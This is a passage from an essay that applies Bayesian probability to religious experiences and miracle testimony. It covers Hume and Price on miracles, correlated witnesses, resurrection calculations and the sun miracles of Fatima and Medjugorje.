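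The group around a person also seems to matter. In the ceremony study, people's beliefs shifted more if they felt emotionally in tune with the group, and the strength of this effect depended on how much they tended to conform. The BIAL Foundation's *What happens when meditation intersects with psychedelics* (2026) describes a randomised trial at a three-day retreat, where half of a group of experienced meditators received a combination that included DMT. The researchers concluded that experiences with and without the drug had a common foundation but differed in intensity and focus, and that practice, expectations and culture helped shape them.

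None of this shows that what people come to believe is false. A drug could in principle help someone notice something real, as glasses do. But if the drug would produce the same conviction whether or not the belief was true, the conviction is not evidence for the belief. Daniel would need some sign that the drug is more likely to produce the conviction when there is something to perceive.

### Why the feeling of certainty needs explaining

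Teresa of Ávila wrote that after union with God the soul cannot doubt, even years later, that it was in God. She refused to believe that anyone without this certainty had really been united with him.

Reports from DMT users make it hard to accept, as a general rule, that people should trust experiences they find convincing. *Computational spirits* (2026) describes interviews about 36 DMT experiences. In 34 of them, the person reported meeting a conscious being that seemed to exist beyond the self. In a separate analysis of 3,778 accounts posted online, 45% mentioned such beings. People described them as deities (17%), aliens (16%), reptile-like or insect-like creatures (9%) and mythological beings such as "machine elves" (8%). Few Christians or atheists would believe that machine elves exist just because the people who reported meeting them found the experience convincing.

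A feeling of certainty, like a sense of presence, is an experience whose causes may or may not include the truth of what the person feels certain about. She can therefore ask how often people would feel it if they were wrong. If 90% of people who sense a loving presence would feel certain that it was God whether or not he exists, Ruth's certainty adds nothing to the factor of 5 she already had from the presence. If 90% would feel certain when God exists and only 45% when he does not, her certainty would double the factor to 10 and bring her from 20% to about 71%. Nobody has measured either figure, but people feel sure they have met a range of incompatible things, which suggests that the second figure is not very low.

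Ruth's feeling may not fade when she works this out. In one optical illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them and trusts the measurement. Ruth can't check for God's presence by measuring, so her experience deserves more weight than the illusion does. But she can feel completely certain that God was in her kitchen and still judge, from everything she knows, that the probability is 56%. An atheist who feels just as sure that the kitchen was empty should question that feeling in the same way.

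## Other people's reports

Suppose Ruth tells her colleague Sam that someone loving was with her in the kitchen. Her report contains three claims, and Sam can judge each of them separately:

1. She is sincere, so she believes what she is telling him.
2. The experience was as she describes it.
3. Her explanation is right, so someone really was there.

Sam is 95% confident that Ruth is sincere. If she is, he is 90% confident that she describes the experience accurately, and if she does, he is 30% confident that her explanation is right. That makes him about 86% confident that she had the experience and about 26% confident that all three claims are true. Most of his doubt is about the explanation, though Ruth may feel that he is calling her a liar. Similarly, when a patient with chest pain is sure that he is having a heart attack, his doctor believes him about the pain and orders a test to find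 the cause.

### The principle of testimony

Richard Swinburne's principle of testimony is that other people's experiences are probably as they report them, unless there is reason to doubt it. Together with his principle of credulity, it would let someone who has never sensed God rely on people who have. The philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin explains that Swinburne needs this step because Swinburne admits the public evidence alone is too weak to move an unbeliever to believe in God.

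De Bruin objects that nobody can check these witnesses. If two people see a bird in the garden and one correctly identifies it as a bittern, the other learns that his companion can identify birds and can trust him when he reports one that only he saw. On Swinburne's view, God decides who experiences him. Even two people who sense God at the same moment have separate experiences, and neither can use them to test the other's reliability. De Bruin concludes that nobody can get a justified belief in God from other people.

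That goes too far. Sam has worked with Ruth for years and knows whether she exaggerates, which is evidence about how sincere she is and how well she describes things. But he can learn little from it about whether she can distinguish God's presence from something her own mind produced, and de Bruin's objection is good on that point.

A report is usually weaker evidence than the experience itself. In the earlier example, 5% of people would sense a presence if God exists and 1% if not. Suppose also that 1% of people who never had the experience would say they did. The probability of a report is then about 6% if God exists and 2% if not, a Bayes factor of 3. If Sam started at 20%, his confidence should rise to about 43%, while Ruth's rose to 56%.

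This assumes that Sam asked Ruth and would have heard her answer whatever it was. If he reads her story in a magazine that collects such stories, the factor is close to 1, because the magazine would have found some to print whether or not God exists.

### Hume's argument against miracles

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the best-known case against believing reports of miracles in *Of Miracles* (1748). In outline, he argued:

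1. A wise person proportions belief to the evidence.
2. We trust witnesses only because we have found that they are usually right.
3. A miracle breaks a law of nature, and uniform experience supports the laws of nature, so the evidence against a miracle is as strong as evidence from experience can be.
4. So testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be "more miraculous" for the testimony to be false than for the miracle to have happened.

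If a man said he had seen a dead person come back to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that the man was lying or mistaken, or that it had happened. He knew this policy could lead to error. He thought an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly", though the reports were true. The prince had only known a hot climate, so a low credence in frost was reasonable, as long as it was above zero.

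In terms of probability, a report makes a miracle M more likely than not only if

P(M) × P(report | M) > P(not M) × P(report | not M)

A miracle might have a prior probability of one in a million, and a witness might be certain to report it if it happened. The report would then make the miracle more likely than not only if the probability of getting the report without the miracle were below about one in a million.

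Philosophers disagree about whether this is what Hume meant. Millican (2013) summarises John Earman's complaint that Hume's maxim is trivial, because it only tells us to believe in a miracle when the testimony makes it more likely than not. *David Hume's no-miracles argument begets a valid No-Miracles Argument* (2015) argues that attempts to turn the maxim into a Bayesian rule fail. Whatever Hume meant, the inequality is correct, and it is useful because it identifies the probabilities a reader has to estimate.

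### Price's reply

Richard Price, a Welsh minister, replied that ordinary testimony often establishes very improbable events. He argued that if a witness is wrong one time in ten, his word makes an event 90% probable, however improbable it was before, as long as the event is as easy to observe as any other.

Price also prepared his friend Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication after Bayes died. In *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, Stigler (2013) describes how Price later used the essay against Hume. Stigler suspects that Bayes had begun it for the same purpose. *Mr. Bayes and the classics* (2022) finds this unlikely, partly because Bayes would have had at most eight months to read Hume and solve the problem.

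A lottery example, similar to one in Millican's *Weighing Up Hume’s ‘Of Miracles’* (2025), shows where Price's reply is right. A newspaper reports the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets. It is right 99% of the time and otherwise prints a wrong number at random. A woman reads that her ticket has won. Her chance of winning was one in a million, far below the 1% chance of a misprint, so by Hume's maxim it seems she should not believe the report. But to print her number by mistake, the newspaper would have to make an error and also pick her number from the 999,999 wrong ones. The probability of that is about 1 in 100 million. The probability that she won and the newspaper got it right is about 99 in 100 million, so she should be 99% confident that she won.

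Price was wrong to think this always works. Suppose a disease affects one person in a million and a test for it is wrong 0.1% of the time. For every correct positive result there will be about a thousand false ones, so someone who tests positive almost certainly does not have the disease. The two cases differ because the test can be wrong about a healthy person in only one way, while the newspaper could have printed any of 999,999 wrong numbers.

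Millican therefore revises Hume's maxim. Testimony raises the probability of an improbable event above one half only if a false report of that particular event is even less probable than the event itself. For miracles, this means asking how often people report them when they have not happened.

Hume wrote that people enjoy wonder and that religious people may lie for what they think is a holy cause. He compared miracle stories to village gossip, in which neighbours have two young people married once they have met twice. Such errors are not random. If the newspaper's clerk is the woman's friend and, as a joke, names her ticket in one of every ten errors, the probability of a false report that she won is 0.1%, about a thousand times the probability of a true one.

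Hume also claimed that no miracle had enough educated witnesses with reputations to lose, and that miracle stories flourish among "ignorant and barbarous nations". The phrase is contemptuous, but his example supports a sensible point. Alexander, a false prophet of the ancient world, started out in a remote region where nobody was likely to expose him. Millican finds these observations stronger than Hume's maxim.

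Hume's third step has the same gap as the earlier physics calculation about a dead body. Millican notes that Christians agree the dead stay dead when nature takes its course, but claim that God made an exception. Someone who is 50% confident that God exists, and thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that God would raise a particular man, should start with a prior of one in 20,000 for that man's resurrection. An atheist's prior will be much lower.

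### Palonen's model of uncommon events

We know about most ordinary events from testimony too. The physicist Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, asks what follows from this. In his model, people draw balls from an urn and report the colours. Many report a black ball, and one person reports a white one. Palonen assumes that:

- the share of white balls could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely;
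- the error rate of the reports could be anything from 0 to 20%, with every value equally likely;
- all reports have the same error rate, so people mistake black for white as often as white for black.

If we knew that the first n balls were black, the probability that the next was white would be 1/(n + 2), which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. But if we have only n reports of black balls followed by one report of a white ball, the probability that the last ball really was white approaches 50%. This is because a long run of black reports shows both that white balls are rare and that witnesses rarely make mistakes, since mistakes would have produced some reports of white, and these two effects cancel out.

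Palonen then adds known false reports of white balls. With three, the probability that the new report is true falls to about 20%, and he concludes that a record of false reports does not help Hume much. But when there are very many ordinary reports, his formulas give a probability of roughly 1/(k + 2), where k is the number of known false reports. That is about 2% for 50 and 0.1% for 1,000. People have exposed far more than three false miracles, so the model supports Hume better than Palonen suggests. A report of a white ball that everyone agreed was true would double the odds, but no miracle report has such agreement.

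The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful. The urn holds balls of only two colours, so any mistake about a black ball produces a report of a white one. Someone who makes a mistake about a funeral is more likely to get the date wrong than to say that the corpse sat up, which favours the person who reports a miracle. But gossip and the love of wonder make false reports of miracles more likely, which favours the sceptic. Palonen thinks it would be biased to assume, without clear grounds, that reports of uncommon events are less reliable. Hume's examples of forged miracles provide such grounds, at least for religious reports.

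### Adding up witnesses

If the odds of a claim are one to a billion, one witness with a Bayes factor of 10 leaves it very improbable, but nine such witnesses, if independent, have a combined factor of a billion and bring the odds up to even. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of computing machines, concluded that enough independent witnesses can overcome any improbability if each tells the truth more often than not. *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) quotes him and describes how Earman built on the same reasoning. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman argues that any sound theory of evidence must allow testimony to establish even a resurrection. He himself finds Christian doctrines unattractive and thinks that most actual miracle reports deserve little credit.

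The arithmetic changes if the witnesses could all be wrong for the same reason. Let c be the probability that, if the claim is false, a shared cause such as a plot, a rumour or an illusion would make all of them report it. Their combined testimony then has a probability of at least c if the claim is false and at most 1 if it is true, so

total Bayes factor ≤ 1/c

If c is one in a thousand, the total factor cannot exceed 1,000. The table assumes that each witness would certainly report the event if it happened and, without a shared cause, would have a 10% chance of reporting it if it had not.

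| Witnesses | Factor if independent | Factor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 6 | 1 million | 999 |
| 9 | 1 billion | just under 1,000 |

Nine witnesses now raise odds of one to a billion only to about one to a million, and another thousand would hardly raise them further.

Unanimous agreement can be a bad sign. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied police line-ups, using data from experiments in which witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time and an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, meaning that something draws attention to the suspect and 90% of witnesses pick him whether or not he is guilty. If he starts out 50% likely to be guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000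 is biased, ten witnesses who all agree are weaker evidence than three. Ten witnesses would all pick the culprit in only about one fair line-up in 700, but they would all pick the suspect in about a third of biased ones. Gunn and colleagues compare their result to a Talmudic rule that freed a defendant if his judges unanimously found him guilty.

Witnesses who are kept apart are still not independent if one trick could fool them all. In *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed imagines sensible, honest observers in sealed cells around a stage, who each write down that a man walked on water. They cannot have colluded, but a good enough trick would fool them all. Suppose that before the show a miracle had one chance in a million and such a trick had one in a thousand. Each report fits both explanations equally well, so the trick stays a thousand times as probable as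 the miracle, however many reports there are. A diver under the tank would be more useful. If he would have spotted 99% of such tricks and saw nothing, the odds of a miracle against a trick rise from 1:1,000 to 1:10.

Agreement on something odd can be much stronger evidence. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) points out that two lying witnesses are unlikely to invent the same unusual story independently, so their reports can be worth more together than separately. This depends on where the story could have come from. If two girls in different villages describe a lady in a blue cloak, their agreement is less surprising when both villages have the same statue of the Virgin Mary.

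### Calculations about the resurrection

McGrew and McGrew (2009), in *The Argument from Miracles*, estimate how strongly the historical evidence favours the resurrection of Jesus.

| Evidence | Estimated Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Women who reported an empty tomb and a risen Jesus | 10^2 |
| Thirteen men who said they had seen him and were willing to die for it | 10^3 each, or 10^39 together |
| The conversion of Paul, who had persecuted Christians | 10^3 |
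| All the evidence together | 10^44 |

A factor of 10^44 would raise a prior of one in 10^40 to a probability of more than 99.99%. McGrew and McGrew do not estimate the overall probability of the resurrection, since that depends on other evidence about God. They assume that the Gospels and Acts are generally reliable about ordinary matters and accurately report what the disciples claimed.

They admit that the thirteen men, who knew one another, were almost certainly not independent, but argue that this makes the case stronger. News that one apostle had died for his testimony should have frightened the others into giving up, especially if they knew their testimony was false. And if the men encouraged one another to stand firm, they more likely believed what they said, because liars would have little power to inspire each other to die.

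This is a good argument against a conspiracy. *Was the Resurrection a Conspiracy?* (2025) supports it with a formula for the probability that at least one of n conspirators confesses within t years, if each has a probability p of confessing in any year:

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If each of three conspirators has a 10% chance of confessing in any given year, the chance of exposure within ten years is 96%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 26%, so the result depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured for the apostles. The formula also assumes that one person's confession does not affect another's, and a confession helps us only if someone recorded it and the record survived. Above all, the calculation bears only on whether the witnesses were sincere, since people who are honestly mistaken have nothing to confess.

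McGrew and McGrew answer that an honest mistake would require more than a dozen people to have matching hallucinations of Jesus talking and eating with them, repeatedly, for over a month. That would be extraordinary, but we know about the meals and conversations only from the texts, which may have changed the story. Later Gospel writers knew earlier Gospels, and the 500 witnesses appear in a single report by Paul, so they count as one source. *Response Bayes, Skeptics, and the Resurrection* makes a related objection. People who argue this way use ordinary evidence to show that the Gospel writers were reliable, then assume they are just as reliable when they report something very unlikely. But the unlikely report may itself be a reason to trust them less.

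In a 2025 addendum, McGrew and McGrew withdrew their endorsement of research by Gary Habermas on what most scholars accept. They now highly doubt that most liberal and sceptical scholars would agree that the disciples testified as tradition says. They add that their case does not depend on this, because they have since published their own evidence that the Gospels are reliable.

Their figure of 10^39 requires that, without a resurrection, the chance of getting all thirteen men's testimony was no more than one in 10^39. If there is even one chance in a thousand that a shared error or the growth of a legend would have left us the same accounts, the total factor is at most 1,000. McGrew and McGrew cite two estimates of about that size, which they think are far too high. Swinburne put the probability of the evidence at 1 in 1,000 if Jesus did not rise, and the atheist Michael Martin offhandedly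 put it at 1 in 500. The table shows the result if the evidence was certain to exist given a resurrection.

| Prior for the resurrection | Factor of 500 (Martin) | Factor of 1,000 (Swinburne) | Factor of 10^44 (McGrew and McGrew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 91% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| One in a million | 0.05% | 0.1% | nearly 100% |

With factors of 500 or 1,000, the answer depends mainly on the prior. Thomas Crisp has also argued that the historical case does not make the resurrection very probable. Lydia McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, replies that he tries to judge a detailed historical argument without studying the history. The same objection could be made against a sceptic who sets the chance of a shared error at one in a thousand without looking at the history.

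One way to estimate the chance of a shared error is to look at other religions. Eleven men besides Joseph Smith, the founder of the Latter-day Saints, said they had seen the golden plates from which he said he translated the Book of Mormon. *The Book of Mormon Witnesses, The Miracle of the Sun*, by a member of that church, notes that many of them later left the church, and still finds their testimony too weak to compel belief on its own. If each man's testimony had a factor of 1,000 and the testimonies were independent, the combined factor would be 10^33. Christians who reject the Book of Mormon must think that something other than the truth can produce this much agreement. They may reply that the apostles faced greater danger, but it is hard to see how that difference could reduce the chance of a shared error to one in 10^39.

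### Private experiences that turned out to be real

Researchers have found ways to check some experiences, although De Bruin is right that nobody can share another person's. Some people say they know they are dreaming while they dream. The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in the 1950s that nobody can make judgments while sound asleep, and many sleep researchers assumed these "lucid dreamers" had briefly woken up. In 1975 the British psychologist Keith Hearne asked Alan Worsley, a frequent lucid dreamer, to signal during a dream. During rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, the body is largely paralysed but the eyes can move. Worsley swept his eyes from side to side in the agreed pattern while instruments showed he was in REM sleep. Stephen LaBerge in California independently obtained the same result a few years later.

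People with synaesthesia may see a particular colour whenever they read or hear a certain letter or word. Sceptics suspected them of inventing the colours or speaking in metaphors. The most useful test is to ask for the colours again much later without warning. In a 1993 study by Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues, synaesthetes gave matching answers for about 92% of the words after a year. People without synaesthesia managed about 38% after only a week. A good memory could produce some of this consistency, so researchers also test whether the colours interfere with other tasks. For example, someone who sees A as red may be slower to name the ink colour of a green A.

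Differences in mental imagery are harder to test because some people report that nothing happens when they try to picture something. In 1880 the English scientist Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table. Some described it almost as if they could see it, while others told him that "mental imagery" was only a figure of speech. Later researchers found that Galton had exaggerated how many scientists were in the second group, but some people do lack visual imagery, a condition now called aphantasia. Measuring pupils is a good test because most people's pupils shrink slightly when they imagine something bright. In 2022 Lachlan Kay and colleagues found no such effect in a group with aphantasia, although their pupils reacted normally to real light. Their pupils also widened when the task was harder, which suggests that they were trying to form images.

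All these tests depended on finding something that would be improbable if the report were false. A similar test could support some religious and paranormal reports. If people who say they have left their bodies could regularly read a random number hidden on top of a cupboard, it would be hard to argue that they had only imagined leaving. Ruth's sense of a loving presence gives researchers nothing similar to check, so they could at most confirm that she had it.

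### Sleep paralysis: a real experience with a wrong explanation

Some people wake in the night unable to move, feel a weight on their chest and sense someone evil in the room. People in Newfoundland traditionally blamed the "Old Hag", people elsewhere have blamed demons or witches, and some Americans have concluded that aliens abducted them. Most of these people are sincere and describe the experience well. They are experiencing sleep paralysis, in which the muscle paralysis of REM sleep continues after a person partly wakes, and dream images can mix with the real bedroom.

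In 1992 Tomoka Takeuchi and colleagues in Japan deliberately induced sleep paralysis. They woke 16 volunteers at chosen points in the night, kept them up for an hour and let them go back to sleep, which often sent them straight into REM sleep. The 64 interruptions produced six episodes of sleep paralysis, five of them when the sleeper had entered REM sleep directly. Recordings showed signs of wakefulness in the brain while the muscles remained limp.

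Disturbed sleep is enough to produce the experience, so the experience is no more evidence for a demon than Daniel's drug experience was for God, though someone could still insist that a demon attacks people whenever their sleep goes wrong in this way. The witnesses were honest, so people who dismissed their reports as lies were mistaken, as were those who took that honesty as a reason to believe the Old Hag was the cause.

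### Assuming that other minds are like one's own

People doubted lucid dreamers and synaesthetes for so long partly because we tend to use our own minds as a model for everyone else's. Someone who cannot picture a breakfast table may assume that people who say they can are speaking loosely. Someone who pictures it vividly may assume that a person who denies having images has misunderstood the question.

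A person's own mind is some evidence about other people's, but it is a sample of one. The formula for the magician's coin, (h + 1)/(n + 2), roughly shows how much it should count. A man who has no mental images and knows nothing about anyone else has seen one case out of one, so he should be 2/3 confident that the next person is like him. If he then asks 98 other people and 95 of them describe vivid images, he has four cases without images out of 99, counting himself, and his confidence should fall to 5/101, or about 5%.

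Believers and sceptics both make this mistake about religion. An atheist who has never sensed a presence may conclude that people who say they have are lying or ill. A believer who senses God every day may conclude that atheists sense him too and refuse to admit it. Neither conclusion is well founded, because people differ widely in how prone they are to such experiences. These differences make Ruth's account of what she felt more believable, but not her explanation of it.

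People who have had similar experiences can make the same mistake. Sam may once have felt a presence in an empty room, dismissed it, and assumed that what Ruth felt was no more vivid than that.

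## Seeing for oneself: the spinning sun of Fatima and Medjugorje

Sam cannot have Ruth's experience, but anyone willing to travel can look for some reported wonders. For more than a century, crowds at Catholic shrines have reported seeing the sun spin and change colour, and pilgrims still go to Medjugorje, a village in Bosnia, hoping to see it. A doubter can go too, but it is less obvious what he should conclude, whether or not he sees the sun spin.

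### The crowd at Fatima

In May 1917 Lucia dos Santos, a ten-year-old shepherd, said that a lady from heaven had appeared to her and two younger cousins near Fatima, in Portugal. Catholics identify the lady as the Virgin Mary. The children said she came back every month and promised a miracle for October. On 13 October a crowd of, by most estimates, 70,000 to 100,000 people gathered in the rain. The rain stopped, and Lucia told them to look at the sun.

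Witnesses wrote that the sun turned into a pale disc they could watch without pain. Many saw it change colour and whirl like a firework wheel, and some thought it was falling on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima* quotes José Garrett, a law professor, who noticed that the air and the landscape had turned purple. He thought his eyes might be at fault, so he turned his back to the sun and covered them. When he looked again, everything was still purple, and it later turned yellow.

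Astral Codex Ten's *A Buddhist Sun Miracle?* (2026) says that a hundred or more accounts survive, and that only two or three come from people who saw nothing. Evan Harkness-Murphy, in *Your Lady of Fatima*, names one of them, a devout woman called Izabel Brandao de Melo, who tried hard to see what was thrilling the people around her but could not. He also points out that the accounts differ. The journalist Avelino de Almeida, one of the best witnesses, did not himself describe the sun spinning or the landscape changing colour.

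The hundred surviving accounts are good evidence that a great many people saw something strange, but they don't show whether it was 80% of the crowd or 98%, because they aren't a random sample. Suppose a fifth of the people there saw nothing and were a tenth as likely as the others to leave an account. For every 80 accounts from people who saw the miracle, there would then be only two from people who did not, which is close to the ratio in the surviving accounts.

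### Muse's case for a miracle

Ethan Muse, a recent convert to Catholicism, revived the argument about Fatima in 2025. Matthew Adelstein sets out his case in *A Clash of Titans*, a review of a debate between Muse and the Anglican philosopher Dustin Crummett. It runs roughly like this:

1. The children were sincere, because they kept to their story even when an official threatened them, and nobody knows of other healthy children who shared such a delusion.
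2. They announced a miracle for a particular day.
3. On that day nearly everyone in the field, sceptics included, saw the sun behave impossibly.
4. Photographs, clothes that dried too fast and witnesses miles away confirm that there was a second source of light in the sky.
5. Chance and illusion cannot explain all of this, so God put the light there, and Catholicism is true.

Harkness-Murphy does not think the children lied. He suggests that Lucia had the kind of vivid religious fantasy that children can half believe in, and that her cousins came to share it. The parish priest first questioned her about two weeks after the first vision, so the children had plenty of time to compare their accounts. Lucia once asked her cousin Jacinta, in front of the priest, whether the lady had been wearing socks. Their agreement on such details is therefore weak evidence.

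Other children have behaved even more strangely. Adelstein's *Are The Fatima Children Unprecedented?* describes girls at Garabandal, in Spain, who fell into trances of up to nine hours in 1961. They did not react to pin pricks, and they said that Mary talked to them about hay-making. One of them predicted that a blind man would regain his sight in time to see a great miracle, but he died blind.

Lucia was also wrong when she told people on 13 October that the First World War would end that day. It went on for another thirteen months. Muse replies that the promise depended on people doing penance. Jacinta did mention a condition a few days later, but she said the world would end if people did not reform.

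The most technical evidence comes from the priest Philippe Dalleur, who studied shadows in a photograph of the crowd. He concluded that the light came from about 29 degrees above the horizon, although the sun was at about 40 degrees. Eukaryote Writes Blog (2025) doubts this because the calculation involves so many estimates that the sun's true position may lie within the margin of error. Muse answers that about a dozen shadows point to the same place. A dozen measurements by one person can still share an error, so it would help if someone who didn't know the expected answer measured the shadows again.

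Crummett argued that even a real miracle would not confirm much Catholic doctrine. The doctrine comes largely from "secrets" that Lucia wrote down years later, and her prediction of the Second World War appears in a memoir she wrote after the war had started.

Muse's argument also multiplies together the improbabilities of the visions, the prediction and the miracle, which would be right if the three were independent. But a prediction brings a crowd and makes people stare at the sky. If staring at the sun can produce strange sights, the prediction helped to cause them.

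### Spinning suns elsewhere

Alexander at first found Fatima hard to explain, because thousands of people who saw the same thing in daylight are harder to doubt than a lone hiker who sees Bigfoot. Richard Hanania, another sceptic, questions whether the size of the crowd should be so impressive. Alexander responded to the problem in *The Fatima Sun Miracle* (2025) by looking for similar events, and he found at least ten.

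At Heroldsbach, in Germany, about 10,000 people saw a sun miracle in 1949 after several girls reported visions of Mary. A meteorologist went through the witnesses' statements and found little agreement. They variously described the sun as red, yellow, silver or pink, though most said that it rotated. The Catholic Church condemned the visions and for a time excommunicated the girls. It also condemned the visions of Mary Ann Van Hoof, who claimed to see Mary, George Washington and Abraham Lincoln at Necedah, Wisconsin. People in the crowds at Necedah also saw the sun spin in 1950.

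Volunteers in Lubbock, Texas, recorded statements from 247 people who had attended a church feast in 1988. Of these, 186 said they had seen the sun spin, 75 said they had seen Mary and 64 said they had seen Jesus. In Benin City, Nigeria, a crowd of 30,000 was celebrating the centenary of Fatima in 2017 when someone shouted that it was happening again. Witnesses described a dancing sun, but nobody reported anything from the rest of the city of 1.5 million people.

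Alexander concludes that rare weather cannot be the explanation, since it would have to occur every time a child had a vision. He also thinks Mary would be unlikely to perform miracles in support of visions that her own Church calls false. A believer could reply that demons produced those miracles. Alexander compares this reply to a conspiracy theory, and it has the same weakness, because if demons could imitate any miracle, no miracle would count as evidence.

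### What a Buddhist parallel does to the case for Catholicism

All of those crowds were Catholic or had gathered for Mary, so they may have been copying Fatima, or Mary may have caused what they all saw. A case from another religion makes both explanations less plausible. In *Preliminary research into the Miracle of the Sun*, Arthur T drew attention to one at the Dhammakaya temple, a large and controversial Buddhist centre in Bangkok.

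On 6 September 1998, about 20,000 people gathered there for a ceremony. At around 5:30 p.m., some of them began shouting that Luang Pu Sodh, the monk who founded their tradition, was filling the sky, with the sun turning inside his body. Witnesses said that the sun turned pink, blue and indigo and that they could look at it comfortably. When the event was repeated some weeks later, a woman saw all the monks dressed in pink. As at Fatima, a few people saw nothing. One wrote that the more they looked, the more their eyes hurt, although a friend beside them saw what everyone else did.

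Thailand has very few Christians, so most of the crowd had probably never heard of Fatima. But the evidence is weaker than for Fatima. Arthur T relied on machine translations from Thai and found no newspaper coverage from the time, and most of the witnesses were devoted to the temple.

The earlier formula for religious experiences applies here too. The Bayes factor for Catholicism is about (m + n) / n, where m is the chance that Mary would work such a miracle on the announced day if Catholicism is true, n is the chance that natural causes would produce the same reports, and both are small.

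A parallel with no connection to Mary raises n, because it suggests that crowds can have this experience without her. Adelstein adds that parallels lower m, because it would be odd for Mary to try to convince the world with a miracle that looks so much like what people see when they stare at the sun anyway. The figures in the table are invented, and the last column is for someone who starts 10% confident in Catholicism.

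| | m | n | Bayes factor | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no known parallels | 1% | 0.01% | 101 | 92% |
| After parallels raise n | 1% | 0.5% | 3 | 25% |
| After parallels also lower m | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2 | 12% |

The Bangkok reports can therefore take away most of the force of the Fatima reports without contradicting a single witness.

A comment on Arthur T's article lists reasons to think the two events were different. Nobody had predicted the one in Bangkok, and the sun there was low enough that ordinary cloud could have dimmed it. Nobody there reported clothes drying suddenly, and no sceptics testified. A reader of Astral Codex Ten adds that the sun did not seem to fall towards the earth. These differences are real, and someone who thinks they matter should raise n by less. But any two events differ in some details, and Fatima impressed people mainly because of the spinning,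 many-coloured sun that was painless to look at, which both crowds reported.

The same commenter argues that a second sun miracle also counts against the view that only nature exists, since it is one more thing to explain, and that it helps only those who think God works through many religions. The commenter is right that the Bangkok case favours such a God over one who confirms Catholicism alone. The argument about nature is less convincing. The difficult step for a sceptic is accepting that a crowd can have this illusion at all, and a sceptic who accepts that should expect it to happen to more than one crowd.

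Alexander also mentions a Muslim case from November 1978, when a rumour spread through Iran that the faithful would see Ayatollah Khomeini's face in the full moon. A great many people said they did. This is a looser parallel, because the moon has dark patches that people have long seen figures in.

### Husband and wife at Medjugorje

Six children in Medjugorje said in 1981 that Mary had appeared to them, and some of them say she still comes at 6:40 every evening. Visitors have reported spinning suns there for decades. In April 2026 Alexander and his wife went to look, and he describes the trip on Astral Codex Ten.

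He first tried to find out who sees the miracle. If the sun does something strange there, a shopkeeper who has lived in the village for ten years should have seen it about 520 times as often as a pilgrim who stays for a week, but if religious excitement causes the experience, pilgrims should see it more. Hardly anyone would talk to him. One shopkeeper had been there for twenty years and had never seen anything unusual in the sun, though she had watched a disabled woman go up the holy hill on crutches and come down without them. A hotel clerk who had been there for six months knew nobody who had seen a sun miracle. Three or four interviews are weak evidence, but a twenty-year resident who has seen nothing counts somewhat against the idea that the sun itself does something.

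Alexander had also planned to test whether suggestion was enough to make someone see the sun spin, since in many stories one person sees it and points, and then everyone sees it. He meant to grab his wife's shoulder at 6:35, shout that the miracle was happening, and see whether she agreed. At 6:33 she grabbed his shoulder and shouted that it was happening.

She was not joking. For about thirty seconds she stared at the sun, which looked to her like a disc that no longer hurt. It changed colour and seemed to pulse. Alexander, next to her, found it too bright to look at for more than a few seconds. He noticed that the afterimages of the sun and of the bright clouds around it ran together in an odd way, but he would not have called it a miracle. When it was over her eyes were streaming and she had a white spot in the middle of her vision, which went away within about five minutes. (Some pilgrims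 who look for longer do lasting damage to their eyes.)

### Their explanation

The couple compared notes and arrived at a theory with four steps:

1. Thin cloud dims the sun to a level at which people can just about stare at it. Bright clouds around it make it look dimmer still, because the eye judges brightness by contrast. Someone who hopes for a miracle is surprised that it doesn't hurt and keeps looking.
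2. The sun is still bright enough to leave a strong afterimage, which lies exactly on top of it. Afterimages pass through yellow, blue and pink, so the sun itself seems to change colour.
3. The eyes keep making tiny movements of about a degree, twice the width of the sun. Each one leaves a new afterimage beside the last, and together they form a coloured halo that shimmers and pulses as the different parts fade.
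4. With longer staring, the light affects the eye so much that everything the person looks at takes on a tint.

This doesn't explain the most famous part, the spinning. Alexander says only that people tend to see complicated circular patterns as rotating, which he calls a "non-explanation", and he hopes a specialist can do better. He notes that 10 to 20% of the witnesses at Fatima did not mention spinning, and that people at Medjugorje more often speak of pulsing. Perhaps others described a seething halo as spinning because of an early comparison to a firework wheel.

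The tinted landscape is also a problem. Strong light can temporarily tint a person's vision, but doctors have seen this mostly in people who have lost the lens of the eye. A few people at Fatima said they saw the colours even though they had been too afraid to look at the sun. Alexander's wife saw neither spinning nor a tinted landscape, so her experience supports the first three steps much better than the fourth.

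Muse's main objection is about brightness, and on this point Muse has a stronger case than Alexander. The sun at Fatima was high in the sky, and many witnesses placed it in a clear gap between clouds. Alexander thinks people can stare comfortably at about 10,000 nits (a unit of surface brightness), and suggests that a barely visible layer of moisture dimmed the sun after the rain. But the midday sun is brighter than a billion nits. By the figures Alexander quotes, a layer thin enough to leave the disc sharp would let through about 5% of the light, which is still tens of millions of nits. Either people can stare at something far brighter than he supposes, or the cloud was far thicker than the witnesses noticed.

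An earlier candidate explanation was "fire kasina", a Buddhist practice in which people look at a flame and then concentrate on its afterimage. Daniel Ingram, who teaches it, says the afterimage can spin, change colour and seem to come closer, which would include the effects the couple's theory doesn't explain. But people usually need days or weeks of practice for the more dramatic effects, and the crowd at Fatima had perhaps half a minute. Readers who tried staring at the sun told Alexander about effects he judged 1 to 5% as dramatic as those at Fatima.

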